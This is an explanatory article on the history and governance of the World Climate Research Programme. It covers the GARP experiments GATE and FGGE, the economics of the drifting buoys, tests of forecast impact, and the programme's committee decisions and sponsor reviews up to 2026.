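# The World Climate Research Programme and the long-run coordination of climate research

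## What the World Climate Research Programme is and how it began

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is an international body that coordinates research on the Earth's climate. It began in 1980 and has a small paid staff in Geneva. Three organisations sponsor it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency for weather and climate, and its members are states and territories. The International Science Council (ISC), known until 2018 as the International Council for Science (ICSU), is a non-governmental federation of academies and scientific unions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission of UNESCO (IOC) joined them as a sponsor in 1993.

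Through the WCRP, scientists from universities, weather services and national laboratories agree on what to study and measure, and on methods that let them compare their results. The research carries the WCRP's name, but these institutions carry it out and pay for it with money from their own funders.

The founders gave the programme two aims: to find out how far scientists can predict climate, and how far people influence it. Both appear in the research plan in WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979). The sponsors kept them almost word for word in WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993), and WMO's *World Climate Research Programme* (2005), a brochure for the 25th anniversary, still included them.

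### Why climate research needs many countries

Parts of the climate system respond at very different speeds. Experts who met in Geneva in 1979 estimated that the lower atmosphere adjusts to a change in heating in about a week, the upper ocean interacts with the air above it over months to years, and the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust. All these parts exchange heat and water across national borders, so a country that measured only its own territory would miss much of what shapes its climate.

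Measurement is expensive, especially at sea. In 1979 WMO judged that none of the seven monitoring systems under its framework covered the oceans adequately. According to *The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) celebrates its 40th anniversary* (Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer, 2019), a few institutes, such as Scripps and Woods Hole in the United States and Ifremer in France, sent out research cruises independently. A ship can sample only one stretch of one ocean at a time, so several countries have to send ships under a common plan to observe all the basins in roughly the same period.

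Climate models raise a different difficulty. A climate model is a computer program that typically divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates, step by step, how heat, air and water move between them. Many processes, including cloud formation, are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, and each group chooses its own. When two models disagree, researchers can trace the cause only if both groups have run the same experiment and published the results in comparable form. The groups have to agree to do this, because no single laboratory can impose it on the others.

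### Forecasting weather, predicting climate and projecting change

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a given moment. Climate is the statistics of those states over a long period, including the averages, the spread around them and the odds of extremes. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) explained why forecasters who fail to predict the weather might still hope to predict the climate.

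Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors grow. Lorenz estimated that after about a day, motions too small for the models to resolve would cause errors of about one degree in a forecast of the larger weather patterns, and that these errors would then double every three days. At that rate, a one-degree error would reach sixteen degrees in twelve days, though in reality the growth slows as the forecast approaches a random guess. Lorenz put the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

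A climate prediction covers broader conditions, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal overall. It may succeed where a daily forecast fails because some parts of the climate system change slowly. An unusually warm patch of sea can stay warm for months and make some kinds of weather above it more likely. The best-known example is El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world. An El Niño was nearing its peak at the end of November 2026, according to WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026).

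A climate projection describes the climate that would follow if some outside influence changed, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It is not a forecast that the change will happen. Lorenz called this climate prediction "of the second kind". Climate scientists often summarize the result in one number, climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Participants at the 1979 conference thought models could by then estimate the effect of greenhouse gases on global climate to within a factor of about two.

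The WCRP's two aims follow this division fairly closely, and the same institutions can pursue both with the same models. But success with one makes the other harder. Lorenz pointed out that if slow changes in the ocean make the coming decade predictable, that decade is a poor sample of the long-run climate. A modeller who wants to isolate the effect of carbon dioxide must run the model for much longer, until the natural swings average out. In 1974 this was nearly impractical, because the largest models ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so a simulated century took a year or more of computing.

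### From Stockholm to Geneva, 1974 to 1980

The WCRP grew out of the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP), which WMO and ICSU sponsored from 1967 and which was concerned mainly with weather. Zillman (2009), in *A History of Climate Activities*, traces GARP's origin to a 1961 resolution in which the United Nations General Assembly called on the two organisations to develop the possibilities that satellites and computers had opened. John Zillman was president of WMO from 1995 to 2003, so this is an insider's history. GARP had two objectives, better weather forecasts and a scientific basis for predicting climate, but its large field experiments were mainly for forecasting.

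Interest in the climate objective rose in the early 1970s. In 1971 thirty scientists from 14 countries spent three weeks in Stockholm reviewing what was known about human effects on climate, and agreed that people could alter it globally as well as locally. A year later, a United Nations conference on the environment in the same city recommended that GARP investigate the natural and human causes of climatic change. GARP's organising committee took up the recommendation in March 1973 and proposed a conference on the physical basis of climate and on climate modelling.

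About 70 scientists met at Wijk, outside Stockholm, from 29 July to 10 August 1974, according to a foreword by the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, which the history website All Our Yesterdays reproduces in *July 29, 1974*. Until then, climatologists had worked largely with the statistics of past weather. At the meeting, researchers who had spent a decade or so building computer models of the atmosphere's circulation wanted to apply the same mathematics to climate, including the effect of rising carbon dioxide. The conference report included Lorenz's paper on predictability. A proposal to WMO, ICSU and the United Nations Environment Programme for a World Climate Programme followed the meeting.

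Governments wanted to know more about climate because the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, had suffered years of drought and famine, and a run of cold northern winters had prompted press speculation about a new ice age. In 1974 the General Assembly asked WMO for a study of climate change. In its 1977 report, WMO's panel of experts largely dismissed the talk of global cooling, reaffirmed the general expectation of greenhouse warming, and stressed that countries should make better use of the climate knowledge they already had. WMO then decided to call a World Climate Conference.

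The conference ran in Geneva from 12 to 23 February 1979. The organisers had commissioned review papers and circulated them for criticism beforehand, which the International Science Council says set a standard for later efforts. About 350 specialists from 53 countries, including agronomists, doctors and economists, discussed the papers in the first week. In the second week, a smaller group of invited experts drew up a declaration. They reported that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 15 per cent in a century and was rising by about 0.4 per cent a year. They considered it "plausible" that this would warm the lower atmosphere, and possible that some effects would be detectable before 2000 and significant before 2050.

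The declaration called on nations to foresee and prevent harmful human changes to the climate, but its programme consisted of research, data collection, practical applications and studies of impacts. Several of the review papers had concluded that there was no immediate need to regulate human activities to protect the climate, and one working group found little agreement among scientists on the size or timing of future change. The case for a research programme in 1979 rested on how little was known about future change, and there was not yet an international emissions policy for the research to serve.

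A few months later WMO's congress of member states established the World Climate Programme, with components for data, applications, impacts and research. The congress wanted WMO and ICSU to run the research component together, so that their partnership in GARP would continue without a break. The two bodies' agreement came into force on 1 January 1980. Some histories date the WCRP from the congress's decision in 1979, but the WCRP itself uses 1980, when the agreement took effect.

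### The programme since 1980 and its parts

In its first decades the WCRP worked mainly through large projects. A tropical ocean programme ran from 1985 to 1994, the World Ocean Circulation Experiment ended in 2002, and a project on water and energy has been a core project since 1990. In 1988 WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and in 1993 the IOC became the WCRP's third sponsor. A strategic framework for 2005 to 2015 was meant to bring the separate projects together. After a conference in Denver in 2011, the WCRP organised part of its work around Grand Challenges, which were time-limited themes that spanned the projects. A 2018 review by the sponsors informed a strategic plan for 2019 to 2028. By April 2026, according to WCRP (2026), the programme had lost its United States grant and part of its WMO funding, and was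 drawing on its reserve while it planned for 2029 onwards.

The main parts of the programme in 2026 are these:

- The Joint Scientific Committee, a group of volunteer scientists whom the sponsors choose, sets the agenda.
- The secretariat in Geneva, earlier called the Joint Planning Staff, organises meetings and follows up the committee's decisions.
- Core projects are long-lived research communities. The WCRP lists six: on the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and snow, water and energy, modelling and observations, and regional information.
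- Working groups bring together specialists, mostly in modelling, who agree on common methods and experiments.
- The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is the shared set of experiments that modelling centres around the world run so that they can compare results.
- Lighthouse Activities are time-limited initiatives under the current strategic plan, which WCRP (2021) introduced as a way to make critical progress in the near term.
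- International project offices are small staffs, each supporting one project or activity at the expense of a host country or agency.

### Coordinating, funding, assessing and operating

Climate science involves coordinating, funding, assessing and operating. Different bodies carry out these four activities, but accounts of the field often confuse them. For the network of buoys that scientists installed across the tropical Pacific to observe El Niño, coordinating means agreeing where the buoys should go, what they should measure and who may use the data. Funding means buying the buoys and paying for the ships that service them. Assessing, which is the work of the IPCC, means reading the published research and telling governments what it shows. Operating means keeping the buoys running year after year, as weather services do with their stations.

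The WCRP coordinates climate research. Under the 1993 WCRP agreement, it may initiate experiments on particular phenomena, recommend priorities to national institutes and funding agencies, help start international projects, and spread results, but it has no power to order any of this. The sponsors' joint fund supports the committee and its staff. Such money for meetings and planning is called enabling funding.

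Coordination can nevertheless affect where research money goes. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer give the example of the water and energy project, which could not afford to fund research. Scientists whose work fitted its published priorities could say so when they applied to their national agencies for funding. It is much harder to establish how often this changed an agency's decision.

### Four questions for judging a coordinating body

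A body that works through other people's laboratories is hard to evaluate because its reports tend to list everything done under its name without separating out what its coordination added. Four questions help identify that contribution.

The WMO described the WCRP's large projects as dealing with matters too big and complex for any one nation or discipline. This is easy to accept for a survey of every ocean basin within a few years, but less obvious for work that one well-equipped laboratory could have finished by itself, so the claim needs checking project by project.

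National agencies fund the research, so the scale of an international project may depend on whether one or two rich countries are willing to pay, however good the plan is. The coordinating body's own staff and meetings are vulnerable in the same way, as became clear when it lost the American grant.

Some of the research associated with the WCRP would probably have happened without it. When the programme began, oceanographers were already about to launch two major international programmes, which it then took in. Better satellites and faster computers account for a good deal of what climate scientists have learned since. Even Sommeria, who had worked at WMO, and Touzé-Peiffer, writing for the programme's anniversary, granted that many recent advances could have taken place without it. They credited it with bringing research teams together and getting them to share their work. That seems likely,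 but nobody can observe four decades of climate science without the WCRP, so any judgement of its influence will be less certain than an account of the money or ships involved.

One test of a climate research project is whether its work ended or passed to someone who would continue it. Research grants last a few years, but a climate record becomes more valuable the longer it continues without a gap. A buoy network that shuts down when its grant ends leaves a useful but short series of measurements. Some projects should end because they have answered the question that justified them, and the test for those is whether other scientists kept using their data and methods.

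## The GARP field experiments of 1974 and 1979

By the early 1960s meteorologists could forecast the weather by computer, but they knew too little about the state of the atmosphere at the moment a forecast began. A numerical forecast starts from the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at every point on the model's grid. Weather services measured these fairly densely over the northern continents but very sparsely over the oceans, the tropics and the southern hemisphere. Because weather systems travel and interact, a gap in the starting data for one region degrades the forecast for others a few days later.

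Jule Charney, an MIT meteorologist who had led the first successful computer forecasts in 1950, proposed a remedy in 1962. He thought no realistic number of extra ground stations and weather ships could close the gaps. Under his plan, as the historian Heymann (2025) describes it in *Science diplomacy and politics*, engineers would spend five to ten years developing instruments for satellites, balloons, ships and buoys. Scientists would then measure the whole atmosphere once or twice a day for several weeks or months, and use the records to build and test better models. GARP's global experiment of 1978–79 followed this plan fairly closely.

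The models also treated tropical convection poorly, a fault that better starting data would not fix. Over warm seas, moist air rises in tall clouds and carries large amounts of heat to the upper atmosphere, where it affects winds far away. Models can represent these clouds only by approximate formulas, a method called parameterisation. According to *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic* (Zhang, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), GARP's planners made the parameterisation of convection a central concern from the beginning. GARP addressed convection in the tropical experiment of 1974 and the starting data in the global experiment of 1979.

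### The agreement of 1967

The programme began as Cold War diplomacy. Early in 1961 an adviser to the Kennedy administration asked Charney for ideas for peaceful international cooperation in space. Charney and Thomas Malone, then president of the American Meteorological Society, suggested a joint American and Soviet programme on global weather, which would also provide a basis for studying whether people could modify weather and climate on a large scale. Heymann writes that few meteorologists seriously believed in weather modification, but the idea interested politicians and the armed forces, and Charney and Malone made ample use of it. The administration planned to present the proposal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna that June. The summit went badly, and Kennedy took the idea to the United Nations in September instead.

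The General Assembly's 1961 resolution gave the leading role to WMO, which represented the national weather services. Malone wanted university scientists to have a strong position too. He lobbied American officials for a second resolution, which in December 1962 invited ICSU to develop a research programme to complement WMO's.

ICSU's member bodies spent much of the next two years disputing which of them should run it. Bert Bolin, who chaired the first committee, wrote to a friend that the formal difficulties were "just unbelievable". When the committee met in Florence in May 1964, only the United States had submitted a detailed proposal. Bolin persuaded the members to support it and to replace their own committee with a small working group. ICSU accepted the American plan and eventually let Bolin and an ally choose most of the new group, which included two Soviet scientists. The British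 meteorologist Reginald Sutcliffe objected that a few specialists would be free to pursue their own programmes, when atmospheric science needed encouragement "over a broad front".

WMO and ICSU agreed in Rome in October 1967 to establish GARP, and they put a Joint Organizing Committee under Bolin in charge of it. WMO connected the committee to the weather services, which owned stations and communication lines, and ICSU connected it to researchers. Robert White, an American meteorologist and senior administrator, wrote in 1982 that the sponsors had allowed the committee "to operate with great independence and freedom". The committee was free to decide the scientific plan, but it depended on governments for ships, aircraft and places to base them, as it found with its first large experiment.

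### GATE, the Atlantic experiment of 1974

The planners first wanted to study tropical convection in the western Pacific, around the Marshall Islands, where clusters of storm clouds form most often. In March 1970 a planning conference in Brussels moved the experiment to the Atlantic. The only reason given in its published report was that the Pacific site would probably not have enough international support by 1974. Zhang and colleagues found a fuller explanation in a memorandum from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, held in Charney's papers at MIT. The American military would not let the experiment use the Marshall Islands as a base for ships and aircraft. Without a base nearby, the costs and travel times would have been prohibitive for most participating nations.

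The organisers chose Dakar, in Senegal, as the new base and renamed the project the GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE). Japan withdrew and proposed its own experiment in the East China Sea. The planners' scientific criteria had included an ocean free of monsoons. The new site did not meet this criterion, because the African monsoon affects the winds there, but the monsoon did not impede the work. The episode shows that one government's defence department could rule out a site that an international committee had chosen on scientific grounds.

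GATE ran from June to September 1974, in three phases of about three weeks each. More than 5,000 people from 72 countries took part, with 39 ships, 13 aircraft, six satellites and over 1,000 weather stations on land. *Celebrating 50 Years since GATE* (Jenney, Houze and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still the largest field campaign in the history of atmospheric science. Far fewer than 72 countries supplied the expensive equipment. *A Review of the GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE)* (Polavarapu and Austin, 1979) counts 38 ships from ten nations. Most of the other countries must have contributed in smaller ways, such as taking readings at land stations.

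The scientists wanted to learn how small storms affect the large-scale circulation and how the circulation in turn affects the storms. They therefore had to observe several sizes of weather system at once, and they arranged the ships in nested groups:

- **A-scale:** ships spread across the whole Atlantic, together with stations in Africa, followed atmospheric waves thousands of kilometres long.
- **B-scale:** a hexagon of ships off West Africa measured the air flowing into and out of cloud clusters.
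- **C-scale:** a smaller group of ships inside the hexagon observed the organised storms within a cluster.
- **D-scale:** radars on four ships, and aircraft flying through the clouds, recorded individual convective cells.

A single country could study parts of this system, as American scientists had done in the central Pacific in 1967 with aircraft and one research ship. For GATE, the participants stationed fourteen ships within an area of about 500,000 square kilometres, while other ships covered the rest of the ocean. Scientists could then relate what happened inside a storm to the conditions around it at the same hour, which seems to be the clearest benefit of coordination.

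In GATE, six Soviet ships formed the boundary of the hexagon, so the central array depended on them. Two of the Soviet ships had taken part in a rehearsal expedition that the Soviet Union sent to the tropical Atlantic in 1972, which also gave an early indication of how radar on a ship could map rain inside a cloud system. In Dakar, Joachim Kuettner of the United States chaired the team that planned each day's flights, with Yuri Tarbaev of the Soviet Union as vice-chair. Aircraft from several nations flew over the ships together, some as low as 30 metres above the sea, and research flights often lasted more than ten hours.

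### What GATE found about tropical clouds

Modellers in 1974 represented convection as separate cloud towers of various sizes. The GATE radars showed that much of the rain fell from large organised systems, which the planners had not expected to make up a major part of the cloud over the ocean. In these systems, towers with heavy rain stand beside broad decks of cloud that produce lighter, steadier rain. This steadier rain, called stratiform, made up about 40 per cent of the rain measured during GATE.

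The stratiform share matters because water vapour condensing in the cloud deck releases heat high up, while melting snow and evaporating rain cool the air below. When the GATE scientists added the effects of the towers and the decks, they found that tropical storms heated the upper atmosphere more, relative to the lower atmosphere, than anyone had recognised. A model that contained only towers would put the heat too low. The aircraft measurements also showed that rising and sinking currents in storms over the tropical ocean were weaker than those over land by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

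These results contradicted the existing schemes but didn't provide a finished replacement, and Jenney and colleagues consider the research questions behind GATE still highly relevant fifty years later. Scientists used other findings sooner. They measured the waves that travel west from Africa in summer, some of which grow into Atlantic hurricanes, and found wavelengths of 2,000 to 6,000 kilometres. Robert Burpee, one of GATE's two lead forecasters, applied this knowledge to hurricane forecasting and later directed the US National Hurricane Center.

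Some of the measurements were poor. Weather instruments on the ocean buoys worked only about half the time, and salt on the aircraft's sensors sometimes produced false high temperatures. Scientists nevertheless kept using the data for decades. Jenney and colleagues list 338 refereed papers from the first 15 years, against 210 for a later experiment in the western Pacific. They reached 338 by searching journals missed by an older bibliography, which had only 95 papers for GATE. The Pacific figure comes from that older bibliography, so the comparison is probably biased toward GATE. However, neither total includes 104 articles by Soviet scientists.

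### FGGE, the global experiment of 1978–79

The First GARP Global Experiment (FGGE), also called the Global Weather Experiment, ran from December 1978 to November 1979. It aimed to observe the whole atmosphere well enough to find out how much forecasts would improve with better data. The American plan, quoted on the *FGGE* page of the University of Wisconsin's space science centre, also aimed to design the best mix of instruments for routine forecasting afterwards.

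The instruments complemented one another. Polar-orbiting satellites measured temperature at different heights over the whole globe, but they could not measure surface pressure, which forecasters also need to turn those temperatures into a map of pressure. Drifting buoys measured surface pressure in the southern oceans, where the only other readings came from a few islands and passing ships.

The tropics mainly lacked wind measurements. Away from the equator, forecasters can work out much of the wind from the pressure pattern, because the Earth's rotation ties the two together. Near the equator this link is weak, so they have to measure the wind directly. Scientists tracked clouds in repeated pictures from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Balloons drifted with the air at a constant height. Aircraft released dropsondes, small instrument packages that fall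 by parachute and radio back readings on the way down. Aircraft and ships were too expensive to run all year, so the organisers concentrated their use in two special observing periods, from January to March and from May to July 1979.

The buoys were the newest part of the system, and their history is the best documented. The Canadian oceanographer John Garrett presented the results at a meeting in Geneva in December 1979 (WMO/IOC, 1979). Countries had supplied about 368 buoys, 301 of them for the southern hemisphere, and 41 ships from some 15 countries had volunteered to deploy them. The buoys transmitted to an American satellite carrying the French Argos system, which located each buoy and collected its readings. From late March to August, more than 70 per cent of the ocean between latitudes 20 and 65 south lay within 500 kilometres of a buoy with good pressure readings.

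Forecasters could not use all of these readings. NOAA's *The Use of Drifting Buoy Data at NMC* (1980), by David Wright, an Australian meteorologist on attachment to the US national forecasting centre, describes the problems there. In mid-January, during the first special observing period, the buoys still left large gaps in the South Atlantic and the western Indian Ocean. Even in the second period, when coverage was much better, 63 per cent of the centre's 6 a.m. analyses (Greenwich time) contained no buoy data, because none had arrived by the deadline. The automatic checks also missed some faulty readings that a meteorologist would have caught, causing numerous errors in the centre's weather maps of the Southern Hemisphere.

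Research did not have the same deadlines, so data managers collected the late reports and took longer to prepare a more complete set. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments jointly fund, and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States then used data assimilation to turn this set into maps of the entire atmosphere. In data assimilation, a model makes a short forecast, the computer corrects it towards the new observations according to how reliable each one is, and the corrected state becomes the start of the next forecast. This gives a value for every grid point, including those where nobody took measurements.

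Researchers anywhere could now study the global circulation without first reconciling reports from thousands of instruments, and an American archive still distributes the European maps in UCAR's *ECMWF FGGE Global Analyses*. But the maps depended a good deal on the model where observations were scarce, and one year is a very short sample for studying climate.

### How much the new data improved forecasts

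Scientists can measure the value of an observing system by withholding some of its data. They use the same model to produce two sets of forecasts for the same dates, one from all the data and the other without, for example, the buoy data. They then compare both sets with the actual weather.

Wright had an accidental version of this test early in 1979, when the American centre sometimes received no buoy data for days. It was a poor test because the satellite temperature readings were deteriorating in the same months and for a time stopped altogether. Wright was confident that the buoys improved the maps of surface pressure, but had less evidence about forecasts. The best figure came from Leon Guymer, an Australian meteorologist in Melbourne, who compared a southern-hemisphere model with the simplest possible forecast, that the weather would not change. On a standard measure of error in the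 pressure pattern, the model's error was 5.5 points lower in January 1978, before the buoys, and that advantage grew by nearly 2 points in January 1979. Because weather varies from one January to the next and one month from each year is a small sample, Guymer wanted further evaluation before attributing the gain to the buoys.

Kalnay, Atlas and colleagues at NASA ran more controlled tests for summer and winter in *Forecast Impact of Components of the FGGE Observing System* (1984), examining the satellite temperatures, the winds from cloud tracking and the buoys. Their colleagues had found in 1982 that the satellite data improved forecasts. When Kalnay and colleagues repeated the work with a better method of combining observations with the model, the benefit was slightly smaller. This was because the new method extracted more from ordinary weather balloons, so the forecasts without satellite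 data were better and left less room for improvement.

A withholding experiment therefore measures how useful an instrument is to a particular forecasting system, and the result can change when the system does, which is a good reason for several centres to run the tests. British, Japanese, American and European forecasters were all presenting work on the value of different observations by September 1984, when ECMWF devoted its *Annual Seminar on Data Assimilation Systems and Observing System Experiments* (1984) largely to FGGE.

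The longer record supports the view that the southern hemisphere had the most to gain. Before satellites, its observations were so poor that even much better models would have improved forecasts only slightly. By the early 2000s, forecasts for the south were almost as good as those for the north, mainly because of satellites. FGGE gave forecasters an early trial of a satellite observing system, but most of the improvement came from satellites launched in the following decades.

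### Who paid and what lasted

Each country paid for the equipment and services it pledged to GARP, which had no central fund that could buy a global observing system. In GATE, the American contribution alone drew on the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and other agencies. In FGGE, the United States provided the satellite that collected the buoy data, France processed the data free of charge, and other countries gave buoys or time on their ships. Garrett put the cost of the buoy system very roughly at 3.8 million dollars, including 2 million for the buoys and 1 million for data processing. This came to 66 dollars for each day of good data from a southern buoy.

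This way of paying worked well for a single year but less well once the year ended. At the end of November 1979, more than 100 buoys were still sending useful data, and several countries had found that the readings improved their forecasts. But France had promised free processing only until the end of December. Argos estimated that processing the remaining data until the buoys failed would cost about 404,000 francs.

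The delegates in Geneva divided the bill. The United States offered to include the American and Australian buoys in its own contract, and France took responsibility for the French ones. Canada's weather service offered 67,000 francs, although it had no direct interest in the southern hemisphere, and the ICSU representative expected to find 20,000. That left 55,000 francs, roughly 13,000 dollars at the time, which the meeting hoped to cover from unspent FGGE money. A system costing millions had come to depend on this small sum because no agency had a standing duty to keep the buoys reporting, and each extra month needed new contributions.

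The buoys could help only temporarily, because they wear out. NOAA's *U.S. Drifting Buoy Performance During FGGE* (1979) estimated that about half of the 64 American buoys would still work after a year. Wright warned in 1980 that unless someone replaced the failed buoys, southern weather maps would fall back to their old standard and the satellite data would lose much of their value. The archived buoy measurements end in January 1981. The Geneva meeting proposed an interim international group to coordinate buoys, whose members could make commitments for their countries, and asked WMO and the IOC to act on the proposal as soon as possible. Meteorologists wanted a continuing network, but oceanographers thought it was too early for one because they did not yet trust the buoys to measure currents.

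Weather satellites and ordinary stations were more likely to last, because they belonged to agencies that needed them for daily forecasts. Data assimilation also lasted, and by the mid-1980s many weather services worldwide were using it to set the starting conditions for their forecasts.

### How much credit belongs to coordination

White called GARP "a remarkably successful international scientific effort" and a guide for the climate programme that followed. The experiments showed that rival governments could carry out a detailed scientific plan together. But the experiments also had unusual advantages, and a fair judgement has to separate the effects of these from the effects of the organising committee's work.

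Weather services had been exchanging data for about a century. In Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism?*, the historian Paul Edwards compares the arrangement to international post, in which every country gains by letting the mail cross its border. WMO was also building a permanent observing network, the World Weather Watch, which the research directors of the American and Soviet weather services began planning soon after the 1961 resolution. GATE built on this network, so the committee could add to stations that already had staff, budgets and a common way of reporting. According to UCAR, the American university consortium that manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the number of balloon soundings over land in the GATE area nearly tripled from 1973, through additions to the World Weather Watch and the efforts of participating countries.

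GARP's funding also owed much to politics. Zhang and colleagues describe the funding for such an ambitious experiment as a side effect of the Cold War. Kennedy wanted to reduce tension with the Soviet Union, and Heymann adds that the same initiative served hidden military interests in satellites, intelligence and weather control as a possible weapon. Governments were therefore generous for reasons that had little to do with the quality of GARP's plans. A research programme without such motives behind it would probably have more trouble getting ships and aircraft.

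Still, existing institutions and political interest do not fully explain GARP. Routine data exchange would not have placed Soviet ships in a hexagon around a common experiment, or spread 301 buoys across the southern oceans in one year. Not all the weather services wanted GARP, either. Graham Sutton, who directed the British Met Office, had argued that WMO alone should run any such programme, and his successor, John Mason, loudly opposed GARP in 1967. Scientists had to win that argument, and Bolin's small committee gave them a plan to defend.

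It is uncertain how much the experiments depended on Bolin, Charney and Malone. Heymann's account of the early years relies heavily on the recollections of Charney and Malone, who had reason to remember their own roles favourably, and on Bolin's letters, which historians cannot check against other archives. The surviving papers do not show whether WMO could have organised the same experiments alone, as Sutton wanted.

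## How three sponsors and a volunteer committee govern the programme

The WCRP inherited its arrangement from GARP, in which the sponsors appoint a committee of scientists and leave the scientific plan to them. The three sponsors set out their terms in a 1993 agreement. They are supposed to review it every four years, and any of them can end it with two years' notice.

Under the agreement, the WCRP has two intergovernmental sponsors, WMO and the IOC, whose member states guide their priorities, and one non-governmental sponsor, the ISC. Governments can influence the WCRP through WMO and the IOC, which help choose the committee and approve its budget, but governments do not negotiate the research agenda line by line. The sponsors do not set specific priorities either. In *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, which the sponsors commissioned, Slingo, New and colleagues (2018)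 thought this arrangement should continue.

### The committee and the groups below it

Under the 1993 WCRP agreement, the Joint Scientific Committee has 18 seats. Each sponsor submits a list of candidates, and the three must agree on a selection that balances atmospheric, ocean, water and polar science. Members serve four-year terms, which the sponsors can extend by two years at a time. If the sponsors cannot agree, the existing members stay for another year, so one sponsor can delay new appointments but cannot leave the committee empty.

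Slingo and colleagues found that by 2017 national agencies nominated candidates for the committee and each sponsor had a quota of seats, although the agreement mentions neither practice. They doubted that this system attracted the best scientific leaders, and recommended an open call for nominations and a smaller committee.

The committee decides the programme's strategy and priorities, reviews the work of every part, and reports to the sponsors each year. It must meet at least once a year. Between meetings, the chair can act for it and call together the five officers (the chair, the vice-chair and three other members) on urgent matters. The committee may also set up working groups and expert panels within its approved budget, but the agreement contains no explicit power to close them.

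Most detailed plans come from the groups below the Joint Scientific Committee (JSC). Each core project has its own steering committee with at least two co-chairs. Under WCRP's membership guidelines (2022), co-chairs are appointed for their scientific excellence, suitability and diversity. The steering committee manages the project's money, proposes new members and draws up a science plan. The JSC then approves the nominations and the plan or sends them back. It must also approve working groups' recommendations before they have any status in the programme. Some JSC members also act as liaisons to particular projects. In 2026, according to WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026*, a British and a Senegalese scientist shared this role for GEWEX, the water and energy project.

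### A director with two superiors

The director, who runs the secretariat, answers to the committee's chair on scientific and technical work and to the secretary-general of WMO on money and administration. The chair acts for all three sponsors. The sponsors choose the director by consensus after hearing from the committee's officers, but the secretary-general makes the appointment. The director is normally a WMO employee based at its headquarters.

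This division can affect a core project that wants money from a company or foundation, because WMO has to approve the donor even if the committee thinks the project's science is excellent. At the committee's session in April 2026, the secretariat explained that no WCRP activity may engage with a donor until WMO has checked the risk to its reputation, even if the money would pass through another institution. The committee receives a one-page summary for information. Many participants found the procedure too burdensome, so the committee asked the secretariat to discuss a simpler one with WMO.

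### What the committee decided in April 2026

The session took place online, with three days of open meetings followed by two closed ones for committee members. The WCRP record of decisions shows fairly clearly that the committee's authority is strongest over who may lead work in the programme's name.

The committee approved the atmosphere project's nominations but told it to recruit more actively in the Global South, where countries are more vulnerable to climate change and have less of a voice in international climate science. It also approved the ocean project's nominations and new membership terms. It held back GEWEX's two proposed new members for further discussion because too few of that project's members came from the Global South.

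In 2023, according to WCRP's *JSC 44 Report*, the committee had already told GEWEX to return with a set of three nominees that included a woman and represented the Global South and earlier-career scientists. By 2026 the committee noted that the project's gender balance had improved. The pressure may have helped, although the record does not show what else changed in those three years. Some projects have adopted numerical targets. CLIVAR, the ocean project, expects no gender to make up more than 60 per cent of its steering committee and at least a third of members to live outside high-income countries.

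Withholding a nomination affects a scientist's role in the WCRP but not their job or research grants. The committee can therefore shape a project's leadership much more directly than its research.

The committee also ordered a systematic assessment of all the core projects and Lighthouse Activities to identify their achievements, gaps and overlaps. A task team was to start on this before the committee's next closed meeting, in the last quarter of 2026. The committee approved a workshop to plan the next strategy only on condition that someone raised extra money or offered help in kind.

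Finding officers was a more basic problem. The committee asked the secretariat to remind members that they had until 31 May to stand. If nobody volunteered to be chair or vice-chair, Tim Naish of New Zealand and Cristiana Stan of the United States were willing to serve another two years. The project on regional information had an absent co-chair and asked for clear guidance on what to do. Volunteers have other jobs, and the programme has few ways to hold them to their duties.

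### How the sponsors reviewed the programme in 2009 and 2018

The sponsors have twice asked outside panels whether these arrangements work. The first report, ICSU's *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, appeared in February 2009. The panel consisted of scientists who knew the programme and representatives of the sponsors and of an international group of research funders. It met three times in 2008 and used interviews and questionnaires to find out what the WCRP gave scientists, sponsors and users that they would not otherwise have had.

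The panel considered the programme's greatest value to be its international networking, through which scientists set joint objectives and work together. But it concluded that the WCRP lacked the focus, planning and funding to meet the challenges of climate change. It also pointed out that the sponsors had not updated their agreement for fifteen years. Its ninth recommendation, which was not binding, was that the sponsors meet regularly to review their responsibilities.

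The second review ran from February to October 2017, and the sponsors published it in 2018. Julia Slingo, a British climate scientist, chaired a panel of seven. The panel met in Paris during the committee's annual session and then in Geneva, where they interviewed the leaders of the three sponsors and the secretariat's staff. The director, the core projects and the other groups wrote assessments of their own work. The panel also spoke to modelling centres, the IPCC and a representative of research funders.

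This gave the panel good access to people who ran or used the programme, but fewer opportunities to hear from scientists unconnected with it. The report often describes what the panel "heard" without giving the number of people who held a view. Its findings about morale are therefore a credible warning but do not measure how widespread the discontent was.

The most serious finding was that the WCRP had lacked an up-to-date overall strategy since the last one ran out in 2015. Without agreed priorities, the programme struggled to stop less important work, and the core projects increasingly set their own directions. Slingo and colleagues described a structure that had grown largely by adding new groups to the existing ones.

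The committee had little time to correct this because reports filled its meetings. About 70 people attended the 2017 session, so many that the core projects had to report in parallel. Members told the panel that they could not influence the agenda and that others ignored their suggestions. Some members rarely attended. The panel judged that morale on the committee was low enough to harm the whole programme.

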